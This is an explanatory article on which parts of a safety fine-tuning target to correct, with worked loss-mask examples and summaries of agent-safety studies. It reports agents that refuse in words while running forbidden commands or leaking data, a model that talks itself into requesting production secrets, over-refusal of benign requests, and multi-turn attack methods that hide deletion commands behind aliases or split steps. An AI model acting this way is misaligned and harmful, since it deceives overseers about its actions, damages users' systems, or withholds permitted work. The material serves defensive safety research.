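# Selective supervision in safety fine-tuning: which parts of a model's output to correct

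## The parts of an output and the three ways to correct it

In safety fine-tuning, developers train an existing language model on examples so that it declines harmful requests and still carries out legitimate ones. Each example pairs a context (the conversation so far) with a target (the corrected output the model should produce). The standard method, uniform supervision, trains on every token of every target. Selective supervision trains only on chosen examples or chosen parts of their targets.

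The difference is easiest to see in an agent, a model whose output a surrounding program can execute. Suppose a user asks an agent with terminal access to delete `/root`, a directory that the operator's rules protect. The agent can run a shell command or call `finish`, which ends the task. Here are three outputs it might produce.

| Output | Decision | Action | Message to the user | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
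| Clean refusal | Decline | `finish` | "I can't delete that directory, it is protected." | No correction |
| Contradictory refusal | Decline | `rm -rf /root` | "I can't delete that directory, it is protected." | Action-only correction |
| Compliance | Comply | `rm -rf /root` | "Deleting the directory now." | Full correction |

The decision is what the model chooses to do about the request, as shown in its reasoning or text. The action is what the surrounding program executes, and the message is what the user reads. In a chat window, a refusal in the message is usually enough to withhold what the user asked for. For an agent, it may not stop the action. In a contradictory refusal, the message declines the request but the action still deletes the directory. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) and *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) both report such outputs.

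A route is the pipeline's choice of which parts of an example's output to correct. The clean refusal needs no correction. In the contradictory refusal, only the command is wrong, so the pipeline can train on the target's action alone. In the compliant output, the decision is wrong, so the pipeline trains on the whole target: reasoning, action and message. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses these three routes in a defence for tool-using agents.

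### Next-token loss, teacher forcing and the mask

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given the text so far. Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's weights to make the target's tokens more probable. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the target's token. This loss is about 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and about 3.0 for a probability of 0.05, so training pushes hardest on the tokens the model was least likely to write.

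When training scores the sixth token of a target, the model is given the target's first five tokens, even if it would have written different ones. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. It lets the computer score all positions in one pass, but in use the model continues from its own words, which it may not have seen in training.

That drawback affects which correction to use. If a pipeline applied action-only correction to the compliant output, training would teach the model to call `finish` after the target's reasoning, which declines. On its own, the model would still reason towards deletion, so it would have learned to call `finish` after reasoning that it does not produce.

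The loss mask is a list of zeros and ones, one per token, marking which tokens count. For a single example the masked loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})}{\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t}$$

where θ stands for the model's weights, x for the context, y_t for the target's token at position t, y_{<t} for the target's tokens before it, and m_t for the mask. Below is a ten-token target for the deletion request, with tokens simplified and probabilities invented for the purpose.

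| Target token | Model's probability | Loss | Mask, action only | Mask, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | 1 |
| directory | 0.80 | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| is | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | 1 |
| protected | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0 | 1 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0 | 1 |
| finish | 0.05 | 3.00 | 1 | 1 |
| ( | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| refused | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1 | 1 |
| ) | 0.99 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| end of output | 0.98 | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |

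This example roughly matches a contradictory refusal, where the model assigns a high probability to the refusing sentence and a very low one to the call to `finish`. With the action-only mask, the loss is 3.30 divided by 5, or 0.66. With the full mask, it is 4.20 divided by 10, or 0.42. The word `finish` accounts for most of the loss under both masks, but it carries a fifth of the weight under the action-only mask and a tenth under the full one. If an example needs no correction, the mask would be all zeros and the fraction undefined, so the pipeline drops the example.

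Methods also differ in the divisor they use. *ROSS* (AllSpark Team, 2026), a method for retraining a model on its own earlier outputs, divides by the number of unmasked tokens across all examples at once. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) divides by the number of all target tokens, masked or not, so masking some of them does not increase the weight of the rest. On the toy example, this rule would give 0.33.

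A zero in the mask removes a token from the loss but leaves it in the text. Under the action-only mask, the model still processes "That directory is protected." before it predicts `finish`, so it learns to end the task after those words. *ROSS* uses this property to keep a model's mistakes and abandoned attempts in the text while training only on the good continuation that came after them. Training can still change how the model processes the masked words, because the loss on `finish` depends on that processing. The mask removes only the direct training signal to reproduce those words.

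### Why prompts and tool results carry a zero

Developers were using loss masks long before anyone asked which parts of a refusal to correct. The usual mask excludes from the loss everything the model did not write. In *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025), for instance, the loss includes the model's reasoning and tool calls, while the user's words and the tools' replies stay in the context with a mask of zero.

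Masking the prompt mostly avoids wasted effort, because a model in use has to answer questions rather than predict them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that the model may memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them. Masking tool results matters more, because an agent trained on the directory listings that its terminal returned learns to write directory listings itself. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes the same problem in web agents, which invent page contents and confirmation screens instead of calling the tool and reading the answer. The loss still falls smoothly, so the problem doesn't show in the training curve. *AgentMath* (2025) masks the output of a code interpreter for the same reason.

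Masks can also fail silently. Verma cites Qwen3.5, an open model whose chat template lacks the markers that a common training library uses to find the model's own turns. Depending on the library's version, turning on the masking option produces either an error or a mask of all zeros. With the all-zero mask, training runs but the model learns nothing. Developers can easily catch this by checking that the mask is as long as the text and contains at least one 1, then decoding one example and reading it.

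Masking of this kind still leaves supervision uniform, since every token of the target counts toward the loss. Selective supervision also masks some of the target's tokens, or leaves out whole examples.

### Reasons not to correct everything

The simplest reason to correct only part of an output is that much of it is already fine. If the model produces a clean refusal and the target is a different clean refusal, training moves the model from one acceptable wording to another. This doesn't make the model safer, but it changes weights the model uses for everything else.

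Researchers mostly measure how far a model has moved with KL divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability in the first set to its probability in the second, weighted by the probabilities in the first set. For example, a harmless request might allow only two openings, "Sure" and "Sorry", to which the original model gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the trained model gives 0.5 each. The divergence of the trained model from the original is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. It would be zero if training had changed nothing. The divergence of the original from the trained model is about 0.37, so researchers have to state the direction. A developer can add this quantity to the loss on benign examples as a retention term, which keeps the model near its original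 behaviour.

Training a model towards somebody else's wording seems to weaken its reasoning, a loss that researchers call the safety tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), the loss of reasoning accuracy grew with the gap between the safety targets and the model's own writing. Rewriting the targets to close that gap improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% over plain fine-tuning on one safety dataset and by 21.2% on another. This is good evidence that targets can harm reasoning, but weaker evidence for masking, because the method changed the targets and so doesn't show whether training on fewer of their tokens would have helped as much.

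Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, address more directly which tokens matter. They measured the token-by-token KL divergence between a small reasoning model, Qwen3-0.6B, and the same model with a safety prompt, on responses the model wrote to 500 harmful requests without that prompt. The divergence peaked within the first ten tokens and had faded after about thirty. Ordinary fine-tuning weights all positions equally, so they argue that the training signal from the few tokens that determine whether the model complies is diluted by hundreds of tokens that do not. This argument is persuasive for chat, but an agent may issue a command long after the thirtieth token. In a contradictory refusal, training only on the opening would then miss the command that contradicts the refusal.

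The other persistent drawback is over-refusal, which means declining legitimate requests. *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of Qwen3-4B before and after fine-tuning on STAR-1, a set of about a thousand safety examples whose reasoning cites explicit rules. The model's average score on five safety benchmarks rose from 65.66% to 90.23%, but its average over-refusal rate also rose, from 6.04% to 22.03%. Mixing in the dataset's benign examples reduced over-refusal only to 18.18% and lowered the safety score to 83.10%.

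One explanation is that training ties refusal to harmless features that the harmful prompts happen to share. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) gives "inject", "drop" and "execute" as examples, all ordinary words in database work. An agent trained on many refusals to delete protected directories could well start refusing to empty a temporary folder.

The stock sentence that opens a refusal may cause some of a model's refusals of safe requests. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) split refusals into this sentence ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and the rationale that follows it, then fine-tuned base models on 256 safety examples and 1,024 general ones. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 39% of the safe but alarming-looking requests in the XSTest benchmark when trained on both parts, and with 71% when trained on the rationale alone. Compliance with harmful requests stayed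 at 2% on one benchmark and rose from 2% to 6% on another. Kim and Kim removed the stock sentence from the target altogether, which is a stronger intervention than masking it, because a masked sentence would still have preceded the rationale during training.

Getting most of the benefit may also take little data, at least in chat. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that making refusals about 5% of the training set is often enough for a model to respond safely to roughly 95% of toxic prompts.

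### Reasons to correct

An example with no loss does not change the model's weights. If a pipeline checks only the message of the contradictory refusal and lets it pass, the example leaves the model as likely to issue the command as before. Training on other examples may fix the fault by chance, since it adjusts the same weights. A safe outcome can also hide a fault. *ROSS* rejects some solutions that reach the right answer by an invalid derivation, and an agent can likewise stop for a bad reason that will not apply next time.

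Missing a needed correction is much worse than making an unnecessary one, because a missed correction leaves an agent that deletes the directory, while an unnecessary one adds a little drift that a retention term can limit. Uniform supervision also needs no diagnosis, whereas selective supervision relies on a classifier or a reviewing model to find the fault, and any mistakes in that diagnosis carry over into the training. A developer who does not trust the diagnosis can reasonably choose to correct the whole response every time.

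### Levels of selection

Selection can happen at the level of the example, the step, the part of a response or the token, and pipelines often combine them.

Choosing examples is the coarsest method. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) applies it to harmless requests that are written to look like jailbreaks. The pipeline samples four responses to each request from the model, keeps the request if at least one response is not a refusal, and uses a non-refusal as the training target. The 8-billion-parameter model refused these requests 17.5% of the time, and the filter kept 91% of the requests.

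An agent works over many steps, and a failed run usually goes wrong at only one of them. Verma makes this point about preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse outputs. Pairing a whole successful run with a whole failed one penalises every good step in the failed run, which lowers the success rate by about 6.5%, according to Verma. The alternative is to pair two actions taken from the same state.

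A pipeline can select part of the response within a single step. Action-only correction selects the action, Kim and Kim's rationale-only training selects the rationale, and Liu and colleagues select sentence by sentence. Token-level selection is finer still and need not follow the boundaries of any of these units.

Finer selection is not always better, because some tokens only make sense together, and masking part of an action can apparently do more harm than masking all of it. *Agentic On-Policy Distillation Implicitly Reshapes LLMs' ReAct Patterns* (2026) reports an example from a related kind of training, in which a model learns from a teacher's scores on its own outputs. When the experimenters masked the markers that open and close a tool call, removing the loss from them but keeping it on the contents, 4,424 of 15,441 calls were invalid JSON, the format that the tools require. When they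 masked the whole call, 33 of 11,905 were invalid.

Masking the right parts of examples can improve a model more than choosing which examples to train on. *ROSS* retrained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own earlier successful outputs in mathematics, code and instruction following. Training on all of these outputs in full lowered the model's average score from 58.40% to 57.70%, while dropping the examples that a reviewing model rejected gave 58.49%. Masking the weaker passages within the remaining examples raised the score to 62.20%. None of these tasks concerns safety, but the last comparison is unusually clean because both runs used the same examples and differed only in the mask.

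## Telling an unsafe decision from a faulty action

A pipeline must identify what went wrong in an output before correcting it. For an agent given a harmful request, this means checking whether the model decided to decline and whether the action it wrote would do harm if the surrounding program executed it. The two answers give four combinations, shown here for the request to delete `/root`.

| | Safe action | Unsafe action |
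|---|---|---|
| **Safe decision** | The model explains that it can't delete the directory and calls `finish`. *No correction.* | The model gives the same explanation and issues `rm -rf /root`. *Action-only correction.* |
| **Unsafe decision** | The model sets out to delete the directory but mistypes the path, so nothing happens. *Full correction.* | The model announces the deletion and issues `rm -rf /root`. *Full correction.* |

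If a model decides to delete a directory but mistypes the path, a pipeline that checks only actions would not correct the output. The model would keep making the same decision, and would delete the directory once it typed the path correctly. Dai and colleagues train the model on the full target whenever an output lacks a safe decision, as this one does.

### Actions that are harmless by accident

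Failed attempts tend to become successful ones as models improve. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports tests of coding agents on physical tasks, in which no model declined or asked for confirmation, even when the instruction was openly harmful. GPT-6 Astra avoided an unsafe outcome in about 28% of episodes at low reasoning effort. At high effort, this fell to about 6%, and the model carried out every task in the malicious-use category. In some of the harmless episodes, the agent may have rightly ignored a planted instruction, but since no model refused, many were probably failed attempts.

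Agents also make clumsy errors in ordinary work. *The Agent in the Middle* (2026) tested three coding agents on requests that carried web attacks. It classified each attack that failed at the agent as refused, removed when the agent tidied the input, or lost in a malformed or abandoned call. The agents let through 38 to 40 of 44 attacks and completed only 76% to 83% of benign attempts. The errors that stopped a few attacks also disrupted legitimate tasks, and the agents showed no gain from identifying malicious requests.

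Some benchmarks, such as *MobileWorldSafety* (2026), a test of agents that operate Android apps, leave out every run in which the agent never reached the planted instruction. If an agent fell for 40 attacks out of 100 but never reached 20 of them, its attack success rate would be 40 of 80, or 50%, instead of 40%. Leaving these runs out makes sense for measurement, but a training pipeline should keep their output if the text shows an unsafe decision, because that decision can still be corrected.

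When a filter blocks a harmful call, the model has still written that call. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of runs under one kind of stress, but the violation took effect in only 41% because guardrails in the environment stopped the rest. A pipeline should therefore label the call as the model wrote it, before any filter acts.

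### How often words and actions disagree

*Mind the GAP* gives the most detailed count of contradictory refusals. In February 2026, Cartagena and Teixeira gave six models mock tools from six regulated fields, including pharmaceuticals and finance. Each field had seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data, most using a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round safety training), and two with legitimate requests as controls. The system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, was neutral, urged caution about authorisation, or encouraged tool use. Repetitions and other variations brought the total to 17,420 usable runs, each scored into one of four categories.

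| Category | What the scorer found | What it says about decision and action |
|---|---|---|
| TC-safe | No forbidden tool call | Safe action, decision unknown |
| GAP | A text refusal and a forbidden call | Safe decision in words, unsafe action |
| LEAK | A forbidden call, with personal data in the text | Unsafe action, usually an unsafe decision |
| Other unsafe | A forbidden call, with no refusal and no personal data | Unsafe action, no sign of a safe decision |

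The TC-safe category doesn't show whether a model's decision was safe, because a model can fall into it by barely using tools. When the prompt encouraged tool use, DeepSeek V3.2 unexpectedly made fewer calls of every kind, which raised its share of TC-safe runs from 21% to 50%.

With the tool-encouraging prompt, GPT-5.2 refused in text 266 times but made a forbidden tool call alongside 211 of those refusals (79.3%). The rate was 7.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and between 34.3% and 53.2% for the other four models. With the cautious prompt, the rates ranged from 1.0% to 31.3%, but all six models still produced contradictory refusals, 219 in total.

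The 79.3% is the share of refusals that came with a forbidden call. Only forbidden calls that came with a refusal are candidates for action-only correction, so the relevant figure for a pipeline is what fraction of all forbidden calls they make up. Under the same prompt, GPT-5.2 made a forbidden call in about 84% of runs and paired it with a refusal in about 28% of all runs, so this fraction is about a third. For GLM-4.7 it is about 9%.

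Two later studies measured how often tool calls came with a refusal. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, gave seven open models a tool that fetches a web page and asked them to use a particular page for a harmful purpose. A written refusal accompanied 33.6% of the resulting calls. Bonás, Laitz and colleagues (2026), in *Lumen-bench*, sent 30 models unethical workplace requests, such as hiding female applicants from a recruiter, in five languages. Among cases where the model made a call with real arguments, 8.57% had a harmful call accompanied by a refusal or ethical objection. Some of the calls counted were harmless, so the share among harmful calls is somewhat higher. In all these counts, most unsafe actions came without a refusal and would need full correction.

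The order of the refusal and the tool call also matters. The scorer in *Mind the GAP* read only the final message, after all the tool calls had ended. A model could have fetched patient records, noticed the problem and then refused to pass them on. The call would still be a violation, but the refusal would have come too late to influence it. Action-only correction trains the action with the refusal before it, so it doesn't fit outputs where the call came first.

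### Whether a refusal in chat carries over to tools

Models can also refuse a request in chat and then comply with it once they have tools. For *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues wrote 2,304 prompts in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had a plain chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. For each of five open models, they measured the share of harmful requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe call in the matching tool version. Under ordinary prompting, the share ranged from 10% for Command R 7B to 52% for Qwen3-14B. Pressure raised Qwen3-14B's share to 66%.

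Command R did well partly because it rarely used tools. It called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

This gap is between two separate outputs, so it doesn't show that a model refused and acted in the same answer. If a model refuses a request in chat but complies when it has tools, its decision with tools is unsafe and needs full correction. A pipeline has to judge that decision from the agent's own output, regardless of how the model answered the same request in chat.

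The researchers then looked for a cause in the models' activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes text. Earlier work had linked refusal to a single direction in these activations. The researchers estimated this direction by subtracting the average activation on benign chat prompts from the average on harmful ones. They then measured how far each new prompt's activation pointed along it, which gave the strength of the refusal signal. The signal was weaker with tools present in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker signal also predicted unsafe calls. When a run with an unsafe call was compared with a run without one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time.

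If a weak refusal signal caused the unsafe calls, restoring the signal should prevent them. The researchers tested this by overwriting the signal on each tool prompt with its value from the matching chat prompt.

| Model | Unsafe calls that reverted | Through a safe call | Through no call | Unsafe share of remaining calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral-7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
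| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

Restoring the signal mostly stopped models from calling a tool and rarely led to a safer call. Gemma's 90% is also based on few cases, since only 13% of its 300 prompts had produced an unsafe call. In Mistral and Llama, pushing hard enough along the same direction to remove nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of benign ones.

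A stronger tendency to refuse did little to improve the calls that the models still made, which is some reason to train on the action itself. But the test restored only one number at one layer, and refusal may depend on more than that. The tool prompts were also worded differently from the chat prompts, so the tools alone may not explain the gap.

### A pilot that trained only on text refusals

Nawal and colleagues tested whether ordinary refusal training would also fix tool calls. They fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with short written refusals and 80 benign requests with normal answers. The training data contained no tools. They tested the models on 296 other harmful requests, and on benign requests to summarise the same web pages.

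| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before and after | Benign requests that led to a call, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 100.0% → 99.0% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 99.7% → 94.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 100.0% → 95.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 100.0% → 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 99.3% → 100.0% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44.3% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 0.0% |
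| Mistral-7B | 7.8% → 0.0% | 95.3% → 0.0% |

The training carried over to tool calls in the first three models with little loss of benign use. Llama-3.2-3B lost about a fifth of its benign calls. Qwen began to repeat tool-call tokens, and Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool. Granite would have looked the most successful if judged on harmful requests alone.

Each model had only one training run, and all used the same settings, so gentler settings might have avoided the collapses. The pilot shows that training on the message can change the action, but it had no comparison group trained on the calls themselves, so it can't establish whether that would have worked better.

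Even before the training, Mistral-7B's rate of tool calls was a misleading measure of its safety. It called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but 64.5% of its answers without a call were harmful because it answered from memory. The decision was unsafe, but a check on tool calls would miss the harm because it was in the message.

### What a text refusal proves about the decision

When a refusal appears beside an unsafe tool call, the model may have decided to decline but carried out that decision badly. In one transcript from *Behavior Beyond Text*, a user told Gemma 3 27B to retrieve a privileged legal file. The model declined, offered to demonstrate how it would use the search tool, and added that it had only simulated the call. But the log contained a real call with the option for privileged files switched on. Gemma had apparently written its demonstration in a form that a program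 could execute.

In other outputs, the refusal in the text seems to have no effect on the action. GPT-5.2 sometimes replaced social security numbers with "[REDACTED]" in its message but included the actual numbers in its tool call. Cartagena and Teixeira hypothesise in *Mind the GAP* that text and tool calls come from partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the text. Behaviour alone can't establish the mechanism.

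Safety language can also accompany a decision to go ahead. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised a jailbreak in its reasoning and resolved not to bypass security, but then concluded that the system's access controls would catch anything improper and requested four production secrets. A keyword classifier found this pattern in 222 of 254 unsafe Claude runs, though Cartagena and Teixeira treat its counts as approximate. In such outputs, the reasoning ends in a decision to make the call, so the decision itself is unsafe and correcting only the action would leave it in place.

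Nawal and colleagues tested the link between refusal in text and calls by shifting each model's activations along its text-refusal direction as it chose whether to make a call. Compared with a random shift of the same size, this lowered the call rate by 71.4 percentage points in Mistral-Nemo-12B, 33.3 in Hermes-3 and 5.8 in Llama-3.1-8B, but raised it by 11.9 in Qwen2.5-7B. There was no usable comparison for the other three models.

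Mistral-Nemo and Hermes-3 also most often paired a harmful call with a written refusal, in 46.6% and 44.0% of cases. So a model can contradict itself often and still have a strong internal link between refusing and calling. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and Qwen moved in the opposite direction despite contradicting itself almost as often.

Action-only correction may not require the link to exist in advance, because the training can create it. But this helps only if the model reliably writes the refusing words itself before the action.

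### Authority that the model cannot see

A more basic objection is that training cannot make actions safe at all. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, start from the difference between harmful text and harmful actions. Disinformation is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognise it from the text. The harm in an action depends on permission. They write auth(a) for the authority that an action exercises and A for the authority that the user granted, and an action oversteps when

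$$\mathrm{auth}(a) \nsubseteq A.$$

The same command, `delete_user(7731)`, is routine if an administrator ordered it and a breach if the order came from a web page the agent was reading. Li and Zhao conclude that training can teach only surface cues, such as alarming words, and that a check outside the model has to compare each action with the permissions.

The argument holds whenever the context doesn't show whether the user has permission. Suppose many users send the same conversation, and a fraction p of them are authorised to delete the directory. The model receives the same tokens each time, so it cannot tell the users apart, and its lowest possible error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p. If 30% are authorised, a model that always declines wrongly refuses 30% of the users, and changing the loss mask can't lower that error rate.

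Li and Zhao support the wider claim with three earlier studies. In one, a model trained to resist instructions planted in retrieved content carried out 78% of attacks that presented an account deletion as a product test, while the model without this training refused them. Models with such training also failed at the first step on 47% to 77% of benign tasks, compared with 3% for the base model.

The account-deletion result shows that safety training can backfire, but it also weakens the conclusion that action safety can't be learned. The untrained model refused based on the same tokens, so they must have held some useful evidence. Li and Zhao's formal argument shows that permission is missing from the output, but a model chooses its action from the whole context, where an operator can write the permissions. Dai and colleagues report that their trained defence cut the success rate to below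 8% for attacks whose evidence was spread across earlier turns of the conversation.

Models respond to limits stated in the prompt. In *Lumen-bench*, violations fell from 13.64% with a neutral prompt to 2.76% with one that told models to refuse unethical requests. The cautious prompt in *Mind the GAP* raised GPT-5.2's share of runs without a forbidden call from 31% to 73%. But GPT-5.2 improved mostly by not using its tools, as the share of runs with no tool call rose from 22% to 67%. Although avoiding tools is a good response to a forbidden request, it is weak evidence that a model can do a permitted task while staying within its limits.

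Li and Zhao are right that staying within limits is a separate skill. If a user asks an agent to tidy one folder and the agent uses a tool that reorganises the whole account, the decision to help was safe and correct, but the action was too broad. Correcting only the action would train the model to make the narrower tool call.

The objection therefore limits which examples are worth training on. The model can learn to apply the rule protecting `/root` if that rule is in the prompt. If only the labeller knows the rule, the example teaches the model to treat deletion commands in general as unsafe, so the pipeline should add the rule to the prompt or drop the example. The operator still needs an external check for permissions that vary by user and never appear in the context.

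### How judges and parsers assign the labels

Actions are easier to label than decisions because a program can inspect a tool's name and arguments. The 20 rules in *Behavior Beyond Text* flag, for instance, a patient-record call that requests protected health information, or a call that leaves a required approval blank. They flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of benign runs, depending on the model. The rules in *Mind the GAP* flagged 3.8% of all legitimate runs, but 14.2% of DeepSeek's. In one of those, DeepSeek had to check a single logging setting, found it, and then requested the entire configuration. The flag counted as a false positive because the task was legitimate, even though the call was too broad.

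Rules that check one call at a time miss harm that builds up over several calls. Dai and colleagues describe an attack in which one helper function returns `rm -rf`, another returns `/`, and a later request joins and executes them, so no single step contains the whole command.

Counting every tool call as harmful makes the opposite error of flagging harmless actions. For example, a model told to delete evidence under subpoena might use a tool to alert the compliance department. Bonás and colleagues therefore started with 17,791 cases that contained a tool call, removed those that only read data, then removed those with empty arguments, which left 16,822. These filters removed only about 5% of cases, so the researchers relied for nearly all the sorting on a language-model judge, which read the request, the reply and the calls together.

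Malformed calls need a separate rule. Nawal and colleagues counted only well-formed calls, so their count did not distinguish a failed attempt from a decision not to make the call. Bonás and colleagues set aside 32 malformed outputs instead of counting them as refusals. A training pipeline could go further and infer the decision from the surrounding text, which would classify many of these outputs as unsafe decisions with harmless actions.

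The decision is harder to label. Cartagena and Teixeira searched for phrases such as "I cannot" and compared the results with a judge model's verdicts. The two methods agreed 97.1% of the time, and in 135 of the 140 disagreements the phrase search missed a refusal that the judge detected. In a pipeline, this error would send a contradictory refusal to full correction.

A judge handles varied wording better but still needs a definition of refusal. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Llama 3.1 70B told a user that sensitive client details required clearance, asked for confirmation and made the tool call in the same turn. The researchers labelled this compliance. Gemma 3 27B declined to fetch a patient's record without an access request and promised to fetch it once it had a patient number, but had already made the call with an invented number. The researchers labelled this a refusal. The two outputs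 are similar, but the label determines whether a pipeline would correct the whole output or only the call.

High overall agreement with human labels can hide a judge's poor accuracy on outputs that pair a refusal or objection with a harmful call. In *Lumen-bench*, one researcher labelled 83 Portuguese outputs by hand, and the judge agreed on whether the output was harmful in 89% of them. But when the judge assigned the label for a refusal or objection alongside a harmful call, it was right only two-thirds of the time. The sample is small, but this label triggers action-only correction, so a wrong one can leave an unsafe decision uncorrected. Relatively few outputs get this label, so a developer could have people check all of them.

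## Choosing no correction, action-only correction or full correction

After a pipeline labels an output's decision and action, it still needs a safe target and a rule for how much of that target to train on. Dai and colleagues describe both in detail for ReDiR (Reassembling Distributed Risk), their three-route defence.

### Harmful goals spread over several turns

ReDiR is meant for attacks in which no single request looks harmful. Dai and colleagues train and test it mainly on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark from *Unsafer in Many Turns* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite 365 single-request harmful tasks as conversations of two to seven turns each. About 70% of the rewrites hide the harmful command behind an extra layer. For example, the user first makes `backup` another name for a deletion command and later asks the agent to run `backup`. The rest break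 the task into parts that look harmless, such as listing the directories under `/root` and then looping through the list to delete each one.

All six models that Li and colleagues tested became less safe when the tasks were spread over several turns. The attack success rate rose by 16 percentage points on average, and by 27 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. So models refuse some harmful goals when a user states them openly but miss them when the evidence is scattered. ReDiR uses a model's refusals of the open version as targets for the scattered version.

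The training doesn't change the model that acts. Dai and colleagues freeze this base model and train a small encoder that steers it. Before each action, the encoder reads the conversation so far, including tool results, and produces eight vectors (lists of numbers) of the same size as those that represent tokens inside the model. The base model then writes its next output with these vectors as extra context:

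$$p_{\theta,\phi}(y \mid c) = f_\theta\big([X;\, Z_\phi(c)]\big)$$

Here c is the conversation, X the vectors for its tokens, Z the encoder's eight vectors, θ the frozen weights and φ the weights that training can change. The encoder reuses the base model's weights and adds a small set of its own, so it needs only 1.3 to 3.3 MiB of extra memory. Training still makes the target's tokens more probable, as in ordinary fine-tuning, but by changing how the encoder steers. The route determines which of the target's tokens the encoder learns to steer towards.

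### Building a safe target

Dai and colleagues started with 55 of the benchmark's 70 file-system tasks. They ran the base model through each conversation and saved the state just after the user's last request, before the model responded. This gave 78 states from 43 tasks. They dropped two of these states because the agent had already done the harm in an earlier turn, so a better next action could not have prevented it.

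To get a target, the researchers show the same base model the task with its goal made explicit. In the deletion example, the model sees a single request to run `rm -rf /root` instead of a request for a list followed by a request for a loop. The system prompt and tools stay the same. The saved state already includes the user's last turn, so the explicit version uses no later instructions and only puts the existing evidence in one place. They sample eight outputs for each of the 55 tasks, which gives 440 candidates.

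A program then checks that each candidate contains a well-formed call to `finish` with a message, and no other tool call. The program must also be able to locate the call's tokens, because action-only correction depends on knowing where the action begins and ends. But a call to `finish` doesn't prove that the model refused. OpenHands, the agent framework in these tests, provides `finish` to signal that a task or conversation is complete, so an agent also calls it after doing what the user asked.

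A language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the task and the whole candidate. It accepts a candidate only if the text identifies a risk that applies to the task, clearly declines, does not claim to have completed the harmful action, and does not propose or perform another. Dai and colleagues keep candidates accepted with a confidence of at least 0.8, remove duplicates and retain at most three per task. This leaves 52 targets for 28 tasks.

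A dedicated refusal action would make the check easier. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026), agents can call a `refusal_tool` that ends the task and takes a justification, so a program can tell a refusal from a completed task by the tool's name. The design may also make refusals more common without any training. When Agarwal and colleagues gave GPT-4o this tool and a structure for checking safety before acting, its refusal rate rose from 0% to 92% on harmful tasks, but also from 0% to 19% on benign ones.

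### Tasks that yield no target

ReDiR's filters left 27 of the 55 tasks without a target. In some, the model may have complied even with the explicit request. In others, it may have refused in text but failed to call `finish`, which is the fault that action-only correction is meant to fix. Either way, the pipeline has nothing to train on for the tasks the model handles worst.

The size of this loss depends on how many candidates have to pass. If each one passes independently with probability α, at least one of eight passes with probability 1 − (1 − α)⁸, which is about 83% for α = 0.2. *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested a much stricter filter, which kept a prompt only if all five sampled responses were safe. At the same α, it would keep α⁵, or about 0.03%, of prompts. Such a filter mostly selects prompts that the model already handles safely, so the model learns little from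 training on them. On Qwen3-8B, the average of three harmful-response rates and one over-refusal rate rose from 19.6% before training to 21.3% after.

Lee and colleagues got far better results, with the same average falling to 4.5%, when they told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse, then filtered the responses and trained without that instruction. A pipeline that is short of targets could add such an instruction to the explicit version of the task. Refusals that depend on an instruction can be less consistent, though. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the average attack success rate on Qwen3-4B rose from 0.07% to 0.74% when the teacher had only a safety prompt instead of activations shifted towards refusal. Both rates are low enough that the difference matters little for most purposes.

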